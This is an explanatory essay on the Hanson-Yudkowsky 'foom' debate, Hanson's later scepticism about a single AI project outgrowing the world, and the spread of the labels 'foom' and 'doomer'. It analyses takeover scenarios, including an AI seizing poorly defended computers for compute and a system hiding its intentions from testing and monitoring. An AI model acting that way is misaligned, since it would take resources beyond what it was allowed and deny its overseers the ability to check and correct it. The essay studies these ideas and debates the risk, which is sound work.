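# "Foom" after the 2008 debate: Robin Hanson's continued skepticism, the word as a label, and the dispute over who was right

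## What "foom" meant in the original debate

"Foom" is an informal name for a hypothetical event in which one AI system, small and unremarkable at first, improves so quickly that it soon becomes more powerful than the rest of the world combined. The word caught on through a late 2008 debate between Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and theorist on AI, who disagreed about how likely such an event was. Neither persuaded the other, and people still argue about whose view later developments in AI support.

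Hanson teaches at George Mason University in Virginia. He worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993, according to his contributor page at *Reason*. Yudkowsky helped found the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to build AI whose goals fit with human ones. In 2008 the two men shared a blog, Overcoming Bias, where they argued in a long series of alternating posts, most of them from November and December.

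They met again in person in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm, according to Dai and Crowley's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a short reference entry on the forum LessWrong. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first movers of the farming and industrial revolutions did of theirs. Support for Yudkowsky, who argued for the motion, fell from 45 votes to 32, while support for Hanson, who argued against it, fell from 40 to 33. The moderator scored the debate by the change in votes, so Hanson won by losing fewer, though many more listeners were undecided than before. Hanson wrote afterwards that the result probably reflected little on him, since contrarians tend to win such debates. The institute, MIRI for short, then collected the whole exchange in a book, Hanson and Yudkowsky's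 *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), with a transcript of the live debate, a summary by the researcher Kaj Sotala and a technical report by Yudkowsky.

### Two definitions

Yudkowsky's plainest definition of "foom" comes from a post of 1 December 2008. He expected a fast, local increase in capability, where fast meant "weeks or hours rather than years or decades", that would leave the AI "way the hell smarter than anything else around". The AI would also be able to act outside its computer, quickly producing technology that humans would need decades to develop. This would probably include molecular nanotechnology, which builds things molecule by molecule. The AI might start by ordering custom proteins over the internet, with delivery in seventy-two hours.

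Hanson restated the idea several times to disagree with it. In his 2013 version, a cheap machine in a basement takes over the world in something like a weekend. In 2017 he described the scenario step by step. A small team has an AI, and both have tiny resources on a global scale. The team finds a big innovation in the system's architecture, meaning its basic design, and the system becomes much better. Together they find several more such innovations, while everyone else, including rival AI teams, improves far less. (Hanson also allowed for another route, in which the system crosses some natural threshold beyond which larger systems are disproportionately more capable.) Eventually this one system is more effective than the rest of the world combined at some key task, either stealing resources or innovating. It uses that advantage to gather resources until it outweighs everyone else. The whole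 process takes between hours and months.

The two accounts describe the same event, but Hanson's is more useful for testing the idea because it makes explicit how little the rest of the world must achieve in the meantime.

### Speed, locality and size

Foom combines claims about speed, locality and size, and someone can accept one of these while rejecting another. Yudkowsky wrote that most people who objected to his scenario objected to "fast", whereas Hanson objected to "local".

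Yudkowsky's argument did not require a foom as fast as his definition suggested. Ten days after giving the definition, he wrote that a foom lasting two years would still be enough to support the argument. He expected it to be quicker because of the speed of computer hardware. By his rough figures in Hanson and Yudkowsky's volume, processors of the time could run about 10^15 steps one after another in a week, and about 10^19 in a century. A week and a century are utterly different spans to a human, but they are only four powers of ten apart for a process that runs at computer speed, and Yudkowsky saw no reason for such a process to settle into a tempo that people would find comfortable. Hanson answered that if a two-year foom became visible after one year, the world would have a year to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but hardly unheard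 of.

Locality means that the gains stay inside one project. Yudkowsky argued that they would, because AIs of different designs would find it hard to trade what they had learned. Two AIs that each see an apple for the first time will form their own concepts of it and build further thoughts on those concepts, in effect using different languages. Improvements to an AI's own code would be even harder to share. He pointed out that AI projects at the time mostly wrote their own programs from scratch and borrowed little from one another. Hanson thought that gains would spread in the usual ways, through leaks, shared technical standards, trade between suppliers and customers, and plain copying. He told the Jane Street audience that Edinburgh gained something from being early to the Industrial Revolution but did not take over the world.

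The size of the jump was less clear. Hanson guessed that Yudkowsky's AI would have to grow by over twenty orders of magnitude, or sixty doublings (sixty-six would be closer), in roughly a week. That didn't sound right to Yudkowsky, who pictured some years of human work to bring the AI to a critical point, then an improvement of two to six orders of magnitude up to nanotechnology, then some more after that. Part of the gap comes from what each was measuring. Hanson had in mind total capacity to do things, something like economic output. On that measure, an AI that started at the level of one person would need about thirty-three doublings to match the world's population of a little over eight billion, and Hanson assumed that it would start lower.

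### Foom and its neighbours

Writers often use "foom" interchangeably with three other terms, and much of the later confusion about who predicted what starts there.

The oldest of these terms is "intelligence explosion", which comes from the mathematician I. J. Good. A machine better than its makers at designing machines could design a better one, which could do the same in turn. The machines need not belong to a single project. Hanson himself expected growth fast enough to be called an explosion. He wrote in his and Yudkowsky's volume that historical trends suggested watching for a transition, sometime in the next century and lasting several years, to global growth a hundred or a thousand times faster. The world economy now doubles every fifteen or twenty years. It would double about every two months at a hundred times that pace, and about every week at a thousand times. Hanson thought the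 most likely trigger was the em, a scanned human brain that runs as software, and he expected the gains to spread through a competitive economy. Warning that he might have it wrong, Yudkowsky summarised the AI version of this view as a "collective FOOM", in which many specialised AIs trade knowledge and skills and no single one can do the whole job.

An intelligence explosion shared by many AIs would not necessarily be safe for humans. Yudkowsky argued that it is much easier to make the case that AIs will not race ahead of each other than that AIs as a group will not race ahead of humans. Hanson replied that AIs would depend on property rights and similar institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and that exterminating humans would put those institutions at risk. This dispute is separate from the one about foom, so a person can agree with Hanson about foom and with Yudkowsky about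 the danger to humans.

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, is a proposed cause of foom. Yudkowsky compared it to reinvesting the interest on a bond. If the owner spends the interest each year, the total received grows linearly, y = mt. If the owner reinvests it, the growth rate is proportional to the total, dy/dt = my, so the total grows exponentially, y = e^(mt). Yudkowsky argued that human progress had been exponential or slightly faster through the accumulation of knowledge alone, while brains stayed roughly the same. An AI that redesigned its own thinking would also be improving the thing that produces the knowledge, which humans never could. He did not think anyone could solve such equations for a real AI, but he concluded that the process should either fizzle out or explode, since only a very particular law of diminishing returns would produce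 anything in between.

Recursion can occur without foom, and Yudkowsky gave examples. A compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run, may be able to optimise its own code, but it gets faster only once. Eurisko, which the AI researcher Douglas Lenat built in the 1980s, revised some of its own rules for finding rules and then stopped making progress. Hanson had opened with a human example. Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, led a team that built computer tools to help it build better tools. The team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but by the early 1970s it had lost most of its funding and dispersed. Hanson asked why a self-improving AI should do so much better. Yudkowsky thought that the loop in Engelbart's case was too weak because the tools did not change their makers' brains.

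Yudkowsky called recursion the most important factor in foom but "nowhere near being the only such factor". An AI that was improving too slowly to matter might take over thousands of poorly defended computers, or rent them, and the extra computing power could push it past the critical point.

In a "fast takeoff", or "hard takeoff", AI goes quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Yudkowsky treated hard takeoff and foom as the same thing, and so does *AI takeoff*, another LessWrong reference entry, which gives a range of minutes to months. Equating them is unfortunate, because a whole economy can also take off fast. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts how the researcher Paul Christiano revisited some of Hanson's arguments in 2018 and later debated takeoff speed with Yudkowsky. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

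### A worked illustration

Locality matters a great deal, as an invented example shows. Suppose a project has a millionth of the capability of the rest of the world. Twenty doublings multiply capability by 1,048,576, so the project needs about twenty more doublings than the rest of the world to catch up. If the project doubles every *a* weeks and the rest every *b* weeks, the project gains 1/*a* − 1/*b* doublings on the rest each week and catches up after about 20 ÷ (1/*a* − 1/*b*) weeks.

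| Project doubles every | Rest of the world doubles every | Time until the project matches the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | barely grows | about 20 weeks |
| 1 week | 2 weeks | about 40 weeks |
| 1 week | 1 week | never |

In the last row, the project's discoveries leak, and everyone else grows as fast as it does. After twenty weeks the project and the rest of the world are each a million times more capable than when they began, so the project still has a millionth of the total. This is an extremely fast intelligence explosion, but it isn't foom, because the project gains no ground on everyone else. A weekly doubling of the whole economy is also about the upper end of what Hanson thought worth watching for. The middle row fits his view less well. Rivals there grow at an unprecedented pace, yet the project still overtakes them well within the two years that Yudkowsky allowed.

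These calculations assume that doubling times stay fixed, and both men would have objected to that. With strong recursion, each doubling should come sooner than the last. If each took a tenth less time than the one before, and the rest of the world made no progress, the project would complete its twenty doublings in under nine weeks instead of twenty. Hanson found this kind of mathematics unpersuasive. He wrote that dozens of factors usually feed on one another at once and diminishing returns set in, producing ordinary exponential growth with rare jumps to a faster rate. If each doubling took a tenth longer than the last, the twenty doublings would take about fifty-seven weeks, which would give everyone else much more time to copy.

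### Architecture or content

Hanson thought that whether a project could keep such a lead depended on how powerful architecture is in AI, and on how many architectural insights someone could find and how quickly. By architecture he meant the most important and least modular features of a mind, as opposed to its content, the many small, separable pieces of knowledge and skill. Yudkowsky held that intelligence is mostly architecture and that architecture is mostly deep insights. At Jane Street he guessed that about ten more of these insights were missing; a team that found them first might have something that nobody else could soon match. Hanson thought that minds, like cities, are good because many people got a vast number of details right over a long time. He believed that innovation in general comes mostly in small pieces, and that a lone project has no obvious way of getting far ahead in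 those. According to Sotala's summary in Hanson and Yudkowsky's volume, Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at under 1%, while Yudkowsky put it at over 10%. Hanson still told the Jane Street audience that somebody should be working on the possibility that Yudkowsky was right, and that Yudkowsky looked like a good candidate.

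## Hanson's later arguments against foom

Hanson kept writing about foom after the 2013 book, mostly on Overcoming Bias. His argument starts from his claim in the original debate that innovation comes mostly in small pieces, which makes it hard for one AI project to get far ahead. He argues that law and competition can restrain AIs that never get far ahead, so society has little reason to work on controlling AI before it has concrete systems to study. Each step depends on the one before it, so the argument depends most on the claim about innovation.

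### Lumpiness

Hanson calls a field lumpy if a few big advances account for most of its progress. He reads the research on innovation as showing that most fields are not lumpy. One of his examples in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019) was locomotives. The speed and efficiency of the best locomotive in service since about 1800 did not rise perfectly smoothly, but the biggest jumps made up a small part of the total rise.

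Hanson also argues in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022) that broad fields advance more smoothly than narrow ones, because local jumps average out. Simple arithmetic supports this. If a hundred narrow fields advance independently, each by an average of one unit a year with a standard deviation of one unit, their total rises by an average of a hundred units a year with a standard deviation of only ten. Foom needs a breakthrough that is large relative to mental work as a whole. Because mental work is broader than "energy" or "transport", Hanson thinks such a breakthrough would have to be stranger than anything in the history of those fields.

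The arithmetic fails if one discovery improves all hundred fields at once, and Yudkowsky expected deep insights about intelligence to do roughly that. Hanson mocked that idea in *The Betterness Explosion* (2011, reprinted in *Our Future*, a collection of his posts). In the parody, someone finds a grand theory of how to make things better, uses it to improve the theory itself, and is soon good enough at everything to take over the world. Hanson thinks "intelligence", like "betterness", names many separate things that people have to improve one by one. But the parody works only if intelligence is like betterness, which is the point in dispute. Nobody has a general method for making things better, while human brains do seem to have a fairly general method for learning.

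In 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without studying human games and beat the versions that had studied them. Yudkowsky took this as evidence of lumpiness. Hanson replied that one large advance in AI should not much change anyone's estimate of how such advances are distributed, just as one large terrorist attack or earthquake should not much change estimates for those events. Yudkowsky then asked, on Sam Harris's podcast, what would change Hanson's mind "short of the world actually ending".

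Hanson answered in *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness?* (March 2018) that two big lumps in a row would be stronger evidence that AI progress was unusually lumpy. So would an unusual pattern of citations in machine learning, since bigger advances should attract more citations. He cited a study in *Science* that divided each paper's citation count by the average for its discipline and year. After that adjustment, most disciplines fell on the same curve, roughly a lognormal (the logarithm of the citation count follows a bell curve). If machine learning were much lumpier than other fields, a few of its papers should receive an unusually large share of the citations. Hanson predicted that they would not, but the post gave no figures for machine learning to test this.

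It isn't clear that the test could detect what Hanson was looking for. Within weeks he pointed out that researchers might cite an advance according to its rank within its field rather than its absolute size, in which case every field would show the same curve however lumpy its real progress was. He thought this unlikely. But a measure that comes out nearly the same for almost every discipline may be insensitive to differences between them, and in 2019 he told AI Impacts that lumpiness might still vary by field "in some more fundamental sense". He also suggested looking at the value of patents, which seems a better measure.

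The shared curve is also lopsided. If the natural logarithm of citations had a standard deviation of 1.1, for example, the top tenth of papers would collect about 43% of all citations, and the top hundredth about 11%. A power law, another common model of innovation, can be even more lopsided. Most advances can therefore be small while a few matter enormously, and foom would need only one of those few.

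Small steps can also have large effects when each one makes more of them possible. Suppose each improvement to an AI makes possible *r* further improvements of the same size. When *r* is 0.9, one improvement leads to a total of ten, including itself, and when *r* is 0.99, it leads to a hundred. Raising *r* only slightly more, to 1.01, makes the series endless. A reader of Hanson's post similarly argued that many small advances toward the atomic bomb each added nothing to its yield, which then went from zero to 22 kilotons.

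However, if progress comes in small steps, rivals are close behind the leader and should cross the same threshold soon afterwards. Whether that is soon enough depends on how fast progress is after the threshold. A rival three months behind a project that doubles every week is thirteen doublings behind, a factor of about 8,000. Hanson's evidence on lumpiness makes long leads unlikely without showing that short leads are harmless.

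### Many services or one agent

Hanson found a partial ally in Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology. Drexler's report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes a future where advanced AI consists of many narrow services, often from different firms. One service interprets requests, another designs systems, and another tests them. Learning to do a task would be a separate service from doing it. AI would still speed up AI development, but no single agent would rewrite itself. In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), Hanson pointed out that Drexler's argument is about how lumpy tasks are, while his own is about how lumpy innovation is.

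The critics he quoted thought efficiency would lead to the services being recombined into a single agent. Peter McCluskey gave the example of curing cancer, where humans would have to break the problem into narrower goals and check each one. That might delay a cure by hours or by months compared with handing everything to one agent. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agreed that services would arrive first but expected a single agent to beat them at most tasks, because in deep learning, systems trained as a whole tend to outperform systems people have divided into parts.

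Hanson compared these worries to Marx and Engels's prediction that each industry would end up with one monopolist. Economists have studied why firms make some things themselves and buy others, and most do not think unregulated firms would grow without limit. Firms do best by keeping in-house the work that needs tight coordination or is hard to write a contract for. Hanson expected the same of AI, and noted that beginners regularly overestimate how easy it is to build large software with little internal structure.

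The critics have been more accurate about tasks so far. One general-purpose language model now translates, summarises and writes programs, tasks that needed separate products when Drexler wrote. But foom also requires that only one company have such a system, and several companies sell them.

### Law, competition and liability

In *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (August 2017), Hanson compared AIs with organisations. Firms, cities and nations are more powerful than individuals and, he says, smarter, yet none has destroyed the world. Outsiders control organisations by suing them, refusing to deal with them, punishing them informally and forming political coalitions against them, rather than by approving each action or understanding their motives. Owners who lose control of an organisation lose their investment and may face liability, so they have reason to be careful. Hanson saw no reason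 for these pressures to stop working on AIs unless one AI outgrew everyone who could apply them. He therefore considered foom the main reason for society, as opposed to the AI projects themselves, to worry about AI now.

Five years later, Hanson elaborated with the example of a taxi firm. If an AI that schedules the cars stops sending them to waiting passengers, the firm will notice and replace it. An AI that runs the whole firm might defy its investors, but human managers already stage similar coups, and other firms hardly suffer. Hanson would require liability insurance where a loss of control could hurt bystanders, as with cars and planes.

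By 2023 Hanson roughly measured the problem by the "rents" that leaders extract from their positions at the expense of owners, suppliers and customers. He thought people could tolerate AI managers taking two or four times as much, because the economy would be growing so quickly. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose managers' share of output rises from 5% to 20%, so everyone else's falls from 95% to 80%. If the economy doubles every three months, growth makes up that loss in under a month.

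This is a good argument about firms that occasionally go wrong one at a time, but it is weaker if many go wrong together. Competitors restrain each other when their faults are independent, but AIs trained by similar methods on similar data may share faults. Liability is also limited, because no firm or insurer can pay for a catastrophe larger than its assets. Hanson also listed the relationships through which people help and harm each other, and in which AIs might replace them. His list included police, prosecutors, judges and armies, who enforce the restraints.

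Hanson answers that humans will have AI advisers and AIs will have AI competitors. He thinks it quite implausible that all advanced AIs would merge to defeat these checks, as Yudkowsky has claimed they would. But they may not need to merge. The European colonial powers fought each other constantly and still dispossessed many of their native allies.

Paul Christiano, who doubts that AI will take off suddenly and in one place, had described a way for things to go badly without foom. Hanson took him to mean that very smart agents would be harder for their employers to control, and objected that economists who study agents and employers had found no such effect. Hanson told AI Impacts that Christiano had replied that this was not his argument and that he was worried about who would end up with the wealth. Hanson did not see why AI would redistribute wealth more suddenly than other large changes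 do. The two seem to have been arguing about different things, and they left open what happens to people who own little and whose labour nobody needs.

### Waiting for concrete systems

Hanson argues that work on the problems ordinary institutions will face should start later. He reasons that people usually learn to control a thing by studying its details, and that money invested now will pay for more research once those details are available. In 2019 he asked his interviewers to imagine people in the year 1000 setting up a field to study nuclear war or social media addiction.

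Hanson accepted that foom would change this. If AI could arrive all at once with little warning, and the average wait were two centuries, the chance would be about half a percent every year, or nearly 10% over twenty years. He agreed that half a percent a year was high enough to justify doing something. If progress instead comes in many small steps, the arrival date is much less uncertain. A field that is halfway after seventy years is very unlikely to finish in the next five.

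Hanson told AI Impacts that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps several. He based this partly on a 2012 calculation, in which he asked AI researchers how far their specialities had come and extended the same pace into the future. If twenty years had covered a tenth of the distance, for example, the rest would take another 180 years. This method assumes a constant pace, but the pace did not stay constant. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #195* that he thought AIs capable of all remote work might arrive within a year if trends continued, though he added that they might not. Even if that forecast is too short, Hanson's estimate now looks far too long.

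This matters more for Hanson's argument about waiting than for his argument against foom. He told his interviewers that it makes sense to build a field shortly before using it, but that it's crazy to start if the timing is off by a factor of ten. By that standard, a researcher who began in 2019 was not clearly too early.

In *Foom Update* (May 2022), Hanson asked whether the new AI systems of the time should change his mind about foom itself. He conceded that they suggested that architecture substantially influences performance, although not clearly more than in earlier AI. He gave more weight to three other features: the systems' values were simple and separate from the rest of the system, they had done "basically zero" self-reflection or self-improvement, and the best were not much better than the second and third best.

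Readers of the post disputed the second feature. One asked whether models that could write code weren't already a step towards recursive self-improvement. Another proposed the term "HAFOOM", for human-assisted foom, because better tools were making it easier for people to improve AI. AI now does a growing share of that work, as they foresaw. The third feature has held up better. Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one index of capability and trailed it by three points on another. But companies also have unreleased models, so public rankings can't show how far ahead the leader is.

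Hanson said in 2022 that he was "honestly puzzled" by experts who rejected Yudkowsky's scenario and still wanted early work on control. Christiano is the obvious example. Mowshowitz wrote that in November 2026 Christiano was on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, warning about how soon powerful AI might arrive. The two positions are consistent, because a transition that takes several years and involves many companies can still be too quick for research that takes ten. Preparation is more valuable when time is short, whether or not one project is gaining a lead over the others.

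### "AI Risk, Again"

In March 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, Hanson restated his whole position in *AI Risk, Again*. He still expected the whole economy to move to much faster growth, though he now allowed a few centuries for it and named AI of any kind, not just ems, as the most likely cause. What he rejected was the idea that one small venture would bring it about alone. He listed what that would require:

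- The venture finds one extremely potent innovation and keeps others from using it throughout the explosion.
- The resulting system is far smarter in nearly all important areas and can also manage its own, now enormous, internal coordination problems.
- It is a full agent with its own plans and goals, not a tool.
- Its behaviour, which tests had shown to match its owners' goals, becomes almost completely unrelated to them.
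- Testing and monitoring fail to catch the change, because it happens too fast or because the system hides its intentions.

The last two items make foom look less probable by lengthening the list, but they concern whether foom would be a disaster, not whether it would happen. A system that stayed loyal to its makers while outgrowing the rest of the world would still have foomed, and its makers would rule everyone else. Foom could also be dangerous without a change in the system's values. A reader of *Foom Update* had already told Hanson that the main worry was mistakes in a system's original values, which might do little harm until the system became powerful. Hanson replies to that kind of worry that a widely used system would give many warnings as it gradually improved, but this assumes that improvement would be gradual.

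In an April 2023 essay on which fears of AI are reasonable, Hanson observed that very lumpy advances, technologies that improve abilities broadly, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long are each quite rare. If each had a one-in-ten chance and they were independent, all three would coincide once in a thousand cases. But a technology that broadly improves abilities could improve its own development, producing a large lump, and could help its owners keep it secret. If such a technology has a one-in-ten chance, and the lump and the secrecy each have an even chance given what came before, the chance of all three is one in forty, which is low but not negligible.

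Hanson's appeal to history runs into a similar problem of interpretation. He allowed that a single innovation may lie behind each of the three great accelerations (the arrival of humans, farming and industry). But he argued that in each case large parts of the world took off together, and no tiny part suddenly exterminated the rest. This claim depends on the word "suddenly", since modern humans began as a small population and every other human species has since disappeared. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects to the method itself, comparing it to predicting the world after a 100-megaton explosion by extending past economic trends. A trend is a useful guide only while its causes continue, and the dispute is about whether they will.

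He also compared the alarm about ChatGPT with earlier scares. He wrote that roughly every three decades since the 1930s, impressive demonstrations had led many people to fear that machines would soon take all human work, and that each time they were wrong. (In 2017 he had put the interval at a decade or two.) This is a reason for caution about demonstrations, but three or so false alarms are not much evidence. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from a short record, adds one success and one failure to the count, so after three false alarms it gives the next one a one-in-five chance of being right.

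Hanson thought March 2023 was an especially odd time to worry about foom because chatbots were so unlike the "self-improving very-broadly-able full-agents with hidden intentions" in that scenario. That was a reasonable description of the gap at the time, but it has since narrowed, as companies now run language models as agents that plan and carry out long tasks, including AI research. In an addendum a few days later, Hanson set a more demanding standard. He wrote that even to attempt foom, a system would need to be highly competent at designing and testing new architectures, and that it still might not succeed. This standard remains useful because people can check whether a system has that ability.

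In the post, Hanson also responded to an argument resembling Pascal's wager, that extinction would be so bad that even a tiny chance of it justifies slowing AI down. He replied that this assumes the same progress would simply come later, when he feared it might never come. He blamed regulation inspired by nightmare scenarios for preventing most of what nuclear power could have done over seventy years, and he said that vague fears had mostly stopped other promising technologies. Slowing AI might also require a dangerous degree of central control.

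Hanson was right that a slowdown has risks of its own. A slowdown is worthwhile if it reduces the expected harm from catastrophe by more than it increases the expected harm from lasting stagnation. Someone who puts the chance of foom below 1%, as Hanson did, can reasonably reject a policy that adds a few percentage points to the chance of stagnation. But Yudkowsky put it above 10%, which is too high to count as a Pascal's wager, and a later generation can undo stagnation but not extinction. This argument therefore can't settle the dispute about foom, because its conclusion depends mostly on how likely the reader already thinks foom is.

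For the same reason, Hanson preferred to continue on the current path and work harder on control once serious problems appeared. People in 1500, he wrote, could have done little to learn how to control the organisations and weapons of the twentieth century. But nobody in 1500 had an early version of either to experiment on, whereas researchers in 2023 had language models. A closer comparison might be 1933, twelve years before the first atomic bomb, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction and planning would have been mostly guesswork but not pointless.

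### From foom to prejudice

From 2023 Hanson wrote more about why people fear AI. In the April essay he suggested that people "other" AIs, or treat them as alien and threatening, partly because some recoil from the idea of a metal mind. In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* he noted that future humans, like future AIs, may come to have different values and displace the people before them, and asked why anyone should worry more about the AIs. He observed that those most partial to biological humans also accepted the most reasons to worry. He has called differences in othering his best single explanation for why people disagree about AI risk. He returned to the subject on 25 September 2026 in *Don't Other AIs*, which opens with a request to the chatbot Grok 4.6 to summarise how humans usually "other" each other.

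The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replied to the accusation in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*. He agreed that worry about AI involves fear of an uncontrolled other, but doubted that this is always the bad kind of othering. Yudkowsky and people like him are generally happy to care about the welfare of AIs that can feel, even though the AIs are made of silicon. A commenter on Overcoming Bias made the related complaint that Hanson would hand the future to another species regardless of how much it shares human values.

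Prejudice might explain why someone finds foom easy to believe, but it is irrelevant to whether one AI project could outgrow the world. Hanson is sceptical about foom, but he doesn't expect humans to stay in charge. In *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, a conversation published by Richard Hanania, he told Hanania that artificial life would eventually conquer the earth and that its values were unlikely to be very similar to ours.

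## How "foom" and "doomer" became labels

This mix of views makes Hanson hard to place in public arguments about AI, where people mostly divide each other into "doomers" and optimists and often assume that the doomers are the ones who believe in foom. But "foom" and "doomer" began separately, and each has become less precise as more people have used it.

### From a scenario to a synonym

"Foom" was partly a joke from the start. Yudkowsky wrote of "AI go FOOM", like a sound effect in a comic. Hanson may have used the word first, since one search for its origin found nothing earlier than a post of his from 19 November 2008. Both men used it for a specific event, in which one project outgrows the rest of the world. Other people turned it into a verb, so that an AI could "foom", and extended it to related ideas. In 2022, for example, a reader proposed to Hanson a "HAFOOM" that could happen at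 many companies at once.

*Where's the foom?*, a post on LessWrong, was sympathetic to worries about AI, though its title sounds like a taunt. Physicists at Los Alamos had considered whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and the post asked why nobody had published a comparable formal model of the risk from AI. The economist Tyler Cowen had been asking for one too. "Foom" here means roughly "whatever makes AI dangerous". One commenter replied that some version of foom is obviously true to any expert who studies it for long enough, and gave three kinds of reason: most goals give an AI a motive to seek power, intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, and much of the world's critical infrastructure is easy to break. These are reasons to fear a powerful AI, but they don't show that one AI would pull ahead of the others.

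By September 2026 the word could mean any fast takeoff. The blogger Noah Smith used it that way when he introduced *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), a guest essay on his blog by the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam. Smith described a widespread belief in a "fast takeoff" or "FOOM" leading to a technological singularity, and applied the same word to Vernor Vinge's science fiction, without mentioning one project leaving the rest behind. Naam wrote instead of an "intelligence explosion" that might take a year, months or days, and argued that AI's contribution to its own development is too weak to cause one. If he is right, that counts against a shared explosion as much as a local one.

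Smith's sense of "foom" doesn't require the takeoff to be local. Hanson expects the whole economy to take off eventually, so he believes in foom in that sense, even though he is its best-known sceptic.

Most press coverage in 2026 uses terms other than "foom". Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reported on a white paper whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, who did much of the early work on neural networks, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. They warned that a year's worth of advances could happen in weeks once AI automates its own development, although limited computing power, diminishing returns or slow training runs might prevent this. Their warning doesn't depend on one developer winning, so "intelligence explosion" suits it better than "foom". Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, also used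 the newer vocabulary, but argued that AI's gains in tasks a computer can mark, such as coding, may not carry over to research. The newer terms can also mislead readers who treat "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion" as synonyms, because Naam and Salvaggio both question whether the first leads to the second.

Few uses of "foom" are hostile. People who want to insult someone over AI risk generally say "doomer". "Foomer" has appeared as a companion to "doomer" but seems not to have caught on. Hanson's *Foom Update* of May 2022 and Smith's introduction of September 2026 both use "foom" neutrally, while "HAFOOM" and "Where's the foom?" are mild jokes. Some of the hostility is towards the word, not the people who use it. At least one person in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible, has asked others to stop promoting their "cute pet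 name". Someone else replied that "woke" had become politically potent despite being a slightly silly name.

### "Doomer" before and after ChatGPT

"Doomer" was a rare word until 2005, when members of an online forum about peak oil (the point at which world oil production begins its final decline) started sorting one another into optimists, moderates and doomers. Doomers thought civilisation was finished. Some members called themselves doomers. One objected when another did so, writing "You are a fighter, not a doomer" and arguing that nobody who thought all effort futile would have written a book and hundreds of posts. In 2018 users of 4chan, an anonymous message board, gave the name to a cartoon of a man in his twenties who had "simply stopped trying". By 2019 journalists were using it for people who believed it was too late to prevent a climate catastrophe.

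So "doomer" already suggested despair when it became a common name for people worried about AI. The name suits few of them, since most want governments or companies to act. They became much more visible after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The following spring, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a pause in the most advanced AI training, and hundreds of people signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hostile use of the word soon followed. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* complained that the open letter offered rhetorical questions in place of evidence, and joked that everyone should envy AI doomers because having no evidence and no nuance is "extremely convenient".

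Supporters of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that began in 2022 and favours faster technical progress, use "doomer" and "decel", short for "decelerationist", as insults for their opponents. The two labels don't always fit the same person, because "doomer" refers to a forecast and "decel" to a policy. Someone might want to slow AI down only to protect jobs, or might expect a disaster but think a slowdown impossible. In Salon's account of the dispute (2024), doomers believe that artificial general intelligence will most likely kill everyone if anyone builds it before learning how to make it safe, while accelerationists believe that by default it will cure diseases, solve the climate crisis and let people colonise the universe. Both beliefs are about what powerful AI would do, and each is compatible with either side of the argument about foom.

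*Why E/Acc Feels Psychopathic* quotes hostile replies on X to an advertisement for PLZDONTKILLUS, a month-long residency for people who make videos about the dangers of AI. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded e/acc and posts as Beff Jezos, accused "the Doomers" of running propaganda factories and called it evil. The investor Marc Andreessen described AI doomerism as an "inner party" of grifters in Berkeley and an "outer party" of young people who ruin their lives by believing them.

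### Investors and officials

Andreessen had been using the word "doomer" since at least June 2023, when he published *Why AI Will Save the World* through a16z, his venture capital firm. He applied it to people who fear that AI will kill everyone, spread hate speech and misinformation, or take their jobs. He wrote that professional AI safety researchers are "paid to be doomers". He accepted that attacking motives was not enough, and argued that AI is only mathematics and code, lacks the drives that evolution gave to animals, and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. He also asked what evidence would falsify the fear of extinction, a fair request that is close to Cowen's.

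Andreessen's arguments don't address foom. If he is right that AI can't have goals, it won't decide to kill anyone, however fast one project improves. The toaster argument also doesn't answer worries about misinformation or unemployment, which don't depend on machines having goals, so he had to answer those separately, with arguments about censorship and the economics of labour. Calling all three groups doomers makes it easy to miss that he needed a different argument for each.

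Andreessen's better-known essay of that October, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), uses neither "doomer" nor "decel", although its targets are much the same. He named "deceleration" as an enemy, put "existential risk" first in a list of names for a campaign of demoralisation, and included Verdon's pseudonym among his "patron saints". 404 Media took him to be arguing that impeding AI in any way is a form of murder. His claim was slightly narrower, applying the word "murder" to deaths that AI would have prevented. He also wrote that humanity was "poised for an intelligence takeoff", and welcomed it.

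The label reached the White House through David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. On 9 August 2025 Sacks wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", in a post that Cowen reprinted approvingly in *David Sacks is correct* (2025). According to Sacks, these narratives assumed a "rapid take-off", which he described much as others describe foom, though without using the word: the leading model would improve itself, pull far ahead of the others and become a godlike superintelligence. He countered that the leading models performed similarly, kept overtaking one another and were becoming more specialised, though he allowed that this could change.

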